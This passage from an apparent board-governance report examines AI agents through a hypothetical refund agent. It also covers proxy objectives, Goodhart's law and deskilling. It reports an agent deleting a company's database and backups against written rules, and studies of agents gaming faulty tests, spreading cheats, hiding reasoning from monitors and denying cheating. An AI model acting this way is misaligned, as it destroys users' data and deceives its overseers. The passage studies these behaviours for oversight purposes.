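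The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest other copy was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data. Railway confirmed that the agent had used a long-lived token with access to the whole account, and changed its system so that deletions made this way can be undone for 48 hours (Railway, 2026).

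The exclusion of deleting records and backups in the retailer's schedule would have prevented this, but only if the company had enforced it by restricting the agent's access. PocketOS had already given the agent written rules against destructive commands, and when Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Blycha and colleagues distinguish technical permission from legal authority. The agent had only technical permission, because Railway's system accepted the token but nobody at PocketOS had authorised a deletion.

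A test could have exposed the problem earlier. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. PocketOS could have used the token to try to delete a volume it didn't need, and the deletion would have succeeded.

### When to widen the limits

Making an agent ask permission for everything could prevent most of these failures, but the company would lose much of the agent's benefit and might not be much safer. IMDA warns that people who must continually approve agents' actions grow tired and start to trust the machine too much. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reduced the load on its approvers by letting coding agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking.

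A speaker in Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* compares limits to a car's brakes, which let the driver go at the right speed. That is a reason to have limits, but the retailer still has to decide how tight to make them. Suppose 8% of claims, or 3,200 a day, are between £100 and £500, with an average of £200. A tighter limit that sends all of these to clerks would require about 13 more people and cost about £400,000 a year. If the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, its mistakes cost about £1.2 million a year. The tighter limit therefore pays for itself only if the clerks would prevent more than a third of that loss.

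Before the retailer loosens a limit, it needs evidence about the cases the agent would newly decide. Suppose the executives want the agent to settle claims of up to £1,000 itself. Clerks already decide these claims after seeing the agent's proposals, so the company has a record of how often they agree with it. But some clerks will have agreed because they had seen the proposal. For a fair comparison, clerks should decide a sample of claims before seeing the agent's proposals.

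If reviewers then find no serious error in 3,000 cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. It could collect that many cases within a week, but it should spread the sample over several months and include the January peak. Even then, the sample can't show how fraudsters will behave once they learn that the agent pays £1,000 without asking anyone. The retailer should first confirm that its hourly limit stops the agent, then begin with a random tenth of these claims.

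GovTech has widened access to its AI coding agents in steps. In October 2025 it gave two agents to its own staff only, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It then built central logging and tested its defences against attack. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech describes the technical problems it resolved but gives no error rates, so other organisations can copy its sequence of steps but will have to find their own thresholds for moving from one step to the next.

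Companies can also give an agent more freedom if they first make its actions easier to undo. If the retailer suspended accounts for two days before closing them, and told customers how to object, it could reasonably let the agent start a closure and report it, instead of only proposing one.

A company should tighten an agent's limits again when the evidence behind them goes out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that an agent should have less authority when there is less evidence to support it. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the agent should return to its £500 limit until the new model has a record of its own.

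## What is the system optimising, and who chose it?

The refund agent could stay within every limit in its schedule and still treat customers badly, because limits only rule actions out. Its choices among the permitted actions depend on what people trained, instructed or rewarded it to achieve. The retailer wants to refund honest customers promptly and refuse dishonest ones. Nobody can measure that directly when a claim closes, so the agent works towards a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. An obvious proxy is the share of requests the agent closes without human contact.

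### How a wish becomes a number

Many people shape the proxy, and most of them never meet. At the retailer it might happen like this:

| Source | What it contributes | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past claims, in which a refusal counts as correct if the customer never appealed | Whoever assembled the records |
| Instructions | "Resolve requests without involving staff where possible" | The retailer's engineers |
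| Reward | A higher score in training for conversations that end quickly | The supplier's researchers |
| The supplier's product | A dashboard that counts a request as resolved once the chat closes, and a fee of 50p for each | The supplier's product and sales teams |
| Staff targets | 90% of requests closed without human contact | The executives |

A customer who is owed a refund but gives up counts as a success in every row, even though nobody on this list decided to refuse valid claims.

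Directors often inherit the supplier's definition of success without noticing. In *How to avoid an AI failure*, an article for Board Agenda, Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse give the example of recruitment software. One product might favour speed, another candidates who will stay with the company, and a third diversity or potential. A board that approves one of these products has chosen between those aims, whether or not it discussed them. The article also warns that suppliers test their systems to reduce their own liability, which is different from checking that a system suits the customer's values. The article argues from experience and gives no data, but a director can easily test part of the argument by asking what the supplier gets paid for.

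Merely showing an agent the number may affect its behaviour. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others, can teach an agent to chase a visible score, such as an account balance or a performance dashboard. The agents in the study sacrificed the real task to raise the score, including in areas where they had received no such training. Not every agent will necessarily behave this way, but the retailer has little reason to let the refund agent see its own closure rate.

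### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a less reliable guide once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about British monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a call centre notices that short calls usually mean solved problems, and starts paying staff a bonus for short calls. Calls get shorter, partly because staff hang up on customers with difficult problems, so a short call is no longer a good sign that the problem was solved.

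*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour by an AI system that satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's intent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

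A company has to check both the measure and the agent, because even an agent that never cheats will do harm if it pursues a bad measure.

### The policy that closes more requests

Suppose that early in the trial the supplier offers the retailer two settings, neither of which yet meets the board's 0.5% limit on errors. Policy A closes 95% of requests without human contact and wrongly refuses 8% of those. Policy B closes 85% and wrongly refuses 2% of those.

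Each wrong refusal costs £100, made up of the £60 the customer is owed and £40 for complaints and lost future business. Each case the agent passes to a person costs £4, or about a quarter of an hour of a clerk's time, because these are the harder cases.

| Per day | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests closed without human contact | 38,000 | 34,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 3,040 | 680 |
| Cost of wrong refusals | £304,000 | £68,000 |
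| Requests handled by a person | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost of handling them | £8,000 | £24,000 |
| Total cost | £312,000 | £92,000 |

Policy B is £220,000 a day cheaper than policy A, or about £80 million a year, but policy A scores better on the target, which is the number of requests closed. The supplier also prefers policy A, because it earns £2,000 a day more from it.

The conclusion does not depend much on the £100 figure for a wrong refusal. Each day, Policy A saves £16,000 in staff time but wrongly refuses 2,360 more customers, so it is the better policy only if a wrong refusal costs less than about £7.

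Because the retailer's accounts show a wrong refusal as money saved, policy A would also appear to save £141,600 a day in refunds. A board paper might then show more requests closed, lower staff costs and fewer refunds paid. All three figures improve whenever the agent refuses a valid claim, but directors could take them for separate pieces of good news.

The retailer needs a measure that gets worse when that happens. The daily review of 200 of the agent's decisions provides one, since it should find about 16 wrong refusals under policy A and about four under policy B. The difference is large enough to show up in most daily samples. Counting wrong refusals takes much less effort than trying to work out from the agent's design which policy is better.

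### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a bad proxy did not involve cheating. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

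Outside researchers seldom get to see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

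The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that probably included poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

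The software predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A hospital that checked only whether the software predicted cost, as its maker intended, would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, which the software was not designed to predict.

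Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. First they simulated a programme without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by choosing another target. The drawback of predicting chronic conditions was that the selected group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group selected by predicted cost.

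Doctors could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

Later work has mostly confirmed that changing the target helps. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the researchers found that moving away from a target based only on cost reduced the bias by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they later developed a fairer and more accurate version, but that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returned to the case to study how the inputs to such a score affect which patients it selects. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool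 for spotting distorted targets and found that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the better target. A hospital that suspects its target is distorted can therefore start with a small sample of records.

Cost was the usual target across the industry, and Obermeyer and colleagues considered it a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money. A hospital's directors could have questioned it without knowing any statistics, by asking whether the score measured how ill a patient was or how much their care would cost.

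### Cheating that spreads between agents

The health algorithm only produced a score, but an agent can take many different actions to complete a task, including cheating.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected one wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

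Agents that worked alone seldom cheated (7% did in the first experiment). In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid included a sentence in lone agents' instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and did not receive the sentence.

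The sentence accurately described the system, and the rule against cheating still applied. The retailer could easily write a similar sentence, such as "a request is complete when the chat closes", without seeing it as a change to the refund policy.

Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw this work in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning and two cheated after two warnings. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

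Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on the next problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

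Vaid used only programming problems, ran most experiments on a single OpenAI model, and usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So refund agents may not corrupt one another at these rates. The retailer can still take inexpensive precautions, such as starting each claim in a fresh session and preventing agents from consulting past refusals marked "resolved" until an independent reviewer has confirmed them. Vaid similarly recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

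### What test scores tell a buyer

Some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For 20 models, it includes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
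| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures are useful for drawing up a shortlist. A developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A company that buys an agent should find out exactly which model it runs on, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing that model. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should not choose between models based on small differences, such as 4% versus 5%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

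Other tests suggest that the problem is widespread. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking the refund agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a weak check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found that models took them at rates as low as 0%. When models did take a shortcut, their written reasoning included an explicit rationale for it in 72% of episodes, according to Thaman's figures in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Someone who reads a sample of the refund agent's logs might therefore find many of its shortcuts, though not all.

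The retailer can't tell from published rates how often its own agent will cheat. The rate depends on how often a task offers a shortcut and on the instructions, tools and checks around the model, so Gray Swan's 0.8% does not imply 320 cheats a day across 40,000 requests. The tests can also miss cheating. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Reports from ordinary use are even harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and classifies 217 as reward hacking, but nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well.

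A low score also doesn't show whether the company chose the right objective. A model that never cheats would still follow policy A as instructed and wrongly refuse 3,040 customers a day.

The retailer can run a more relevant test itself. It could write 200 claims in which the easiest way to close the case is wrong, such as a claim from a customer who is clearly owed a refund but has stopped replying. If the agent handles all 200 correctly, the retailer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1.5% of such claims. The supplier should not see the test claims in advance, and the retailer should write new ones whenever the model changes.

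### When pay sets the objective

Suppose the head of customer service receives a £20,000 bonus if the agent closes at least 90% of requests without human contact. The manager would earn the bonus under policy A but not under policy B. Policy B would save the company and its customers £220,000 a day but cost the manager £20,000. This conflict can matter even when the manager is honest, if policy A's results look good and nobody has a reason to question them.

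A chief executive whose bonus depends on lower staff costs, or on the share of work that AI does, also has a reason to prefer policy A and to describe it to the board as a success. Directors set executive pay, so they may have helped choose the agent's objective without discussing AI. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had given cost too much weight when it judged its customer service, and a bonus tied to staff costs can make the same mistake part of an executive's contract.

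The retailer could instead base the bonus on total cost, including £100 for each wrong refusal, with reviewers estimating the number of wrong refusals from their samples. Policy B costs much less on that measure. The retailer could also hold back part of the bonus for a year, because some wrongly refused customers complain late and others stop buying.

But once the reviewers' findings affect anyone's bonus, Goodhart's law applies to them too. The head of customer service now gains if reviewers classify doubtful refusals as correct. Vaid cites a similar result from AI training, a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading agents' reasoning. After the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

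At least one measure should therefore have no effect on the agent's training, the supplier's fee, the executives' pay or any other reward. For example, internal audit could phone 100 customers whose claims were refused each quarter and re-examine those claims. A measure that affects nobody's pay is easy to ignore, so the board should set a required response to poor results, as with any other risk limit.

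### Questions a director can ask

None of the following questions requires technical knowledge. The answers are what an executive at the retailer might say.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success for this system, and who decided that? | "The supplier counted every closed chat. We changed it in March to count only correct decisions." | "It's optimised for customer outcomes." | Independent reviewers decide 200 closed requests again |
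| How could the number improve while customers do worse? | "If people who are owed money give up. We found 16 of them in last month's sample." | "The model is extremely accurate." | Internal audit telephones 100 refused customers |
| What does the supplier earn when the number rises? | "It gets 50p for each request closed, so we do the counting ourselves." | "We see the supplier as a partner." | The retailer counts how many customers with closed requests contact it again within 30 days |
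| Whose bonus depends on the number, including yours? | "Mine did last year. I've asked the pay committee to change it." | "Pay is a matter for the committee." | The committee compares bonuses with the results of internal audit's calls |
| What does the agent do when it can't finish a task properly? | "It passed 197 of our 200 test claims to staff and wrongly closed three. We're fixing those." | "It runs on one of the safest models available." | Staff outside the project write new test claims |

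An executive can learn to give the good answers, so directors should also ask to see the result of the check. They should accept "we don't know yet, but we will by the next meeting", which is more useful than a confident but unsupported answer.

The checks work only if reviewers examine the claims properly instead of rushing to approve the agent's refusals. Their results should then carry more weight than the dashboard. If the share of requests closed rises from 85% to 95% but reviewers find 16 wrong refusals in a sample that used to contain four, the board should treat the higher closure rate as a fault to investigate before paying anyone a bonus for it.

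## Which abilities does a company lose when AI does the work?

Reviewers can catch the refund agent's mistakes only if they know what a correct decision looks like. The retailer's current reviewers learned this by settling refunds themselves for years, but in ten years the retailer may employ nobody with that experience.

Deskilling is the loss of human ability, or the failure to develop it, because a machine does the work. It takes four forms.

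| Loss | At the retailer | What might restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people get out of practice | A clerk who hasn't settled an ordinary claim for a year works slowly and misses frauds | Practice |
| Newcomers never learn | A clerk who joined this year has only ever confirmed the agent's proposals | Training by someone who still knows the work |
| Unwritten knowledge leaves with staff | The clerk who knew that one courier often records deliveries it never made takes redundancy | Perhaps nothing, if nobody knows what is missing |
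| The company can't judge the system or its supplier | The supplier reports 99.5% accuracy, and nobody can tell whether it counts errors properly | Hiring an expert, if the company can recognise one |

None of these losses appears in the accounts. Refunds still go out and wage costs stay low until the agent fails, or until the supplier doubles its fee and the retailer finds it has no alternative.

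### The operator who has to take over

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained the problem with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can. The human operator keeps whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why the operator will find this hard:

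- Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the machine may have become a beginner again.
- People learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results. They understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom without practice.
- The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.
- Someone who was not running the plant does not know its current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it.

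Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those people's skills. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The argument applies only partly to the refund agent. Suppose the retailer keeps 20 of its 167 clerks to decide 640 large claims and suspected frauds a day, spending 15 minutes on each. Each clerk now sees 32 of these cases a day instead of about four, and will probably get better at them. Bainbridge made a similar exception for operators who handle frequent alarms. But the clerks no longer see ordinary claims, and they get no practice for the day when the agent starts paying thousands of false claims.

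### Doctors and pilots out of practice

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

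Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other changes between the two periods could also have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure was small and hardly changed.

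A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI, and 36.3% after. By then they had gained more than a year's experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

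Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital planning to give up AI for good would have less reason to worry than one whose AI fails without warning, because the second hospital's doctors would still be used to the help.

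Even if the fall in detection in Poland is real, using AI could be the right choice. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off, a hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of procedures. But the eight points may overstate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in such trials did worse without AI because they had grown used to it.

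Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and researchers have found that some of their skills last better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If refund work is similar, clerks will lose the ability to spot an invented story long before they forget how to use the payment screen.

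Handling an aircraft precisely seems to need practice too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did, so long service does not guarantee that someone can still do the work.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate but rated their own skills highly. One test can't show whether they had ever flown better, but it is a good reason not to rely on how staff rate their own abilities.

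### Newcomers who never learn

A doctor with 28 years' experience can lose a skill, while a trainee who depends on AI from the beginning may never acquire it. Medical educators call the trainee's problem never-skilling, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026).

In a randomised trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with access to AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

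The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. People who supervise code written by an AI system need it too.

Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed it all the coding averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI, and took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway. Nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted, because the quiz came straight after the tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because agents leave the user less to think about.

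A trial with students had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most used AI for explanations. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but lost this advantage when they wrote without AI the following week.

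Fan (2026) reviews these and other trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In one of the largest, Bastani and colleagues tested an AI mathematics tutor with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those given an ordinary version scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on a later exam. Those given a version that offered hints but withheld solutions scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable harm on the exam. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this trial is better evidence that a tool's design affects learning than the comparison of programmers, who chose their own approaches. Fan concludes that AI can help or harm unaided ability, probably depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, and that no study yet shows its effect on the population as a whole.

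AI can therefore teach as well as deskill. Contractor and Reyes cite research suggesting that customer-support agents, the workers most like the retailer's clerks, learned from an AI assistant. They also cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. People who already know a field may find it easier to see why a suggestion is good. A company should not assume that a tool its experts enjoy using will train its juniors, and it should not expect too much from a tool designed to teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a two-year trial of an AI tutor that coached students instead of answering for them. The students' gains were small and no greater than those from ordinary practice software.

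### Where future experts come from

Companies can train young workers only if they hire them. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study US payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap seems to come more from companies hiring fewer young people than from dismissals. A board could easily miss this drop in hiring because nobody announces it.

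SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, cites customer service as one of the occupations where employment of young workers fell while employment of older workers held steady or grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. It remains when they exclude technology firms or allow for higher interest rates.

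Other research finds much smaller effects. According to an industry guide by Digital Applied (2026), an Anthropic study from March 2026 found a small and insignificant difference in unemployment between workers more and less exposed to AI. An IMF analysis of Denmark found no general rise in unemployment either. The Anthropic study did report that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14% less likely to find work in exposed jobs, but described this result as only marginally significant. Unemployment can also stay low if young people take other jobs, so these findings do not rule out a shortage of trained refund specialists or auditors in ten years.

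The retailer knows whether it still hires trainees, so it does not need to settle the national question. If three of its 20 refund specialists leave each year and nobody replaces them, it will have five left after five years. It could recruit from competitors, but they may have stopped training people for the same reason.

### What nobody wrote down

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge. One explanation is that AI reproduces written knowledge more easily than knowledge people gain only by doing the work.

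The retailer can codify some of its clerks' tacit knowledge before they leave. It could record their reasons as they decide 100 difficult old claims aloud. This would probably uncover the rule about the unreliable courier, but it would miss anything those claims did not bring to mind. If Bainbridge is right, a successor who reads the transcript without deciding any claims will not remember much of it. The retailer should do this before it announces redundancies, or at least pay the clerks properly for it.

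A company that loses enough of these abilities can no longer judge the system. Suppose the supplier offers a new version that makes "30% fewer errors" for a higher fee. To check that figure, the retailer needs a set of claims with correct answers. Clerks who once did the work can decide what those answers are. Reviewers who learned the job by reading the agent's decisions may have learned to treat its mistakes as correct, and they would then mark the new version down wherever it fixed them. The retailer would still have the formal right to refuse the upgrade, but real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, would have passed to the supplier.

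### Which abilities to keep

Companies have always let skills go, and most, such as adding columns of figures by hand, are no loss. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact commands to matter less as AI tools spread. Staff who practise an obsolete skill have less time to learn a useful one.

A company should keep an ability if it needs that ability for at least one of four purposes: to check the system, to run without it, to improve it, or to meet a legal duty. The retailer's answers might look like this:

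| Ability | Check the agent | Run without it | Improve it | Meet a legal duty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an ordinary claim is valid | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Know which refunds the law requires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Write test claims and measure error rates | Yes | No | Yes | No | Keep in a few people |
| Calm an angry customer by phone | No | Yes | No | No | Keep |
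| Write a refusal letter from scratch | No | No, templates will do | No | No | Let go |
| Use the old refund software quickly | No | Only while the software exists | No | No | Let go when the software closes |

The company then has to decide how many people need each ability and how good they must be. Two experts in consumer law may be enough to check the agent, but running without the agent for even a day takes far more clerks. The number also depends on how quickly the company could get the ability back. If an agency can supply competent telephone staff within a week, and customers can wait a week, the retailer does not have to employ them all year. But nobody outside the company can supply people who know its products, couriers and repeat fraudsters.

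A company can let an ability go if its only purpose is to keep a service running without the AI system, and the company has decided that it would stop the service if the system were unavailable. If the law requires people to understand a system, as the EU's DORA rules require of directors at financial firms, the company must maintain that understanding even if doing so is expensive.

Executives can draw up this table, but the board should approve it, because an ability can take years to rebuild. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) shows that fewer than half of boards have reviewed how AI, other new technologies and the resulting workforce changes will affect talent and capabilities. NACD wants workforce reports to cover gaps in ability, retraining needs and the supply of future leaders, as well as headcount and turnover. For the refund department, the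 most useful figure might be the number of people who have shown in the past six months that they can settle claims without the agent.

### Practice, tests and junior posts

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The US aviation regulator advises airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest letting long-haul crews, who make few landings, also fly short routes.

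At the retailer, each of the 20 clerks could spend half a day a week settling ordinary claims without seeing the agent's proposals. At £30,000 a year per clerk, this would cost £60,000 a year. The clerks would make 2,400 decisions a week that the retailer could compare with the agent's proposals, so part of the cost would pay for a check the company needs anyway. The clerks should also practise on claims from past frauds, since some weeks may bring no fraud. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so this practice should teach general methods of investigation as well as the answers to old problems.

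Testing people without AI shows whether the practice is working. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons deliberately maintain their ability to work without AI and that they be assessed on it periodically as part of their training. The work people produce with AI is a poor substitute for such tests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even when one has learned far more than the other.

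Twice a year, each clerk could decide 50 past claims that reviewers have already agreed how to decide. The clerks' time would cost only about £1,100 a year. If they decide 90% correctly, the combined score for all 20 clerks is accurate to within about two percentage points, but an individual's score could be eight points out by chance. The retailer can use the test to see whether the department is losing its skill, but should not dismiss anyone over one bad result. If it did, clerks would also have a strong reason to get hold of the answers.

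Protected junior posts cost more. To replace the three specialists who leave each year, the retailer could take on three trainees a year for a two-year programme, so it always has six. Their wages come to £180,000 a year. If they do half as much useful work as an experienced clerk, the net cost is £90,000 a year. Managers under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to leave these posts vacant, so the board should fund them separately from the department's budget.

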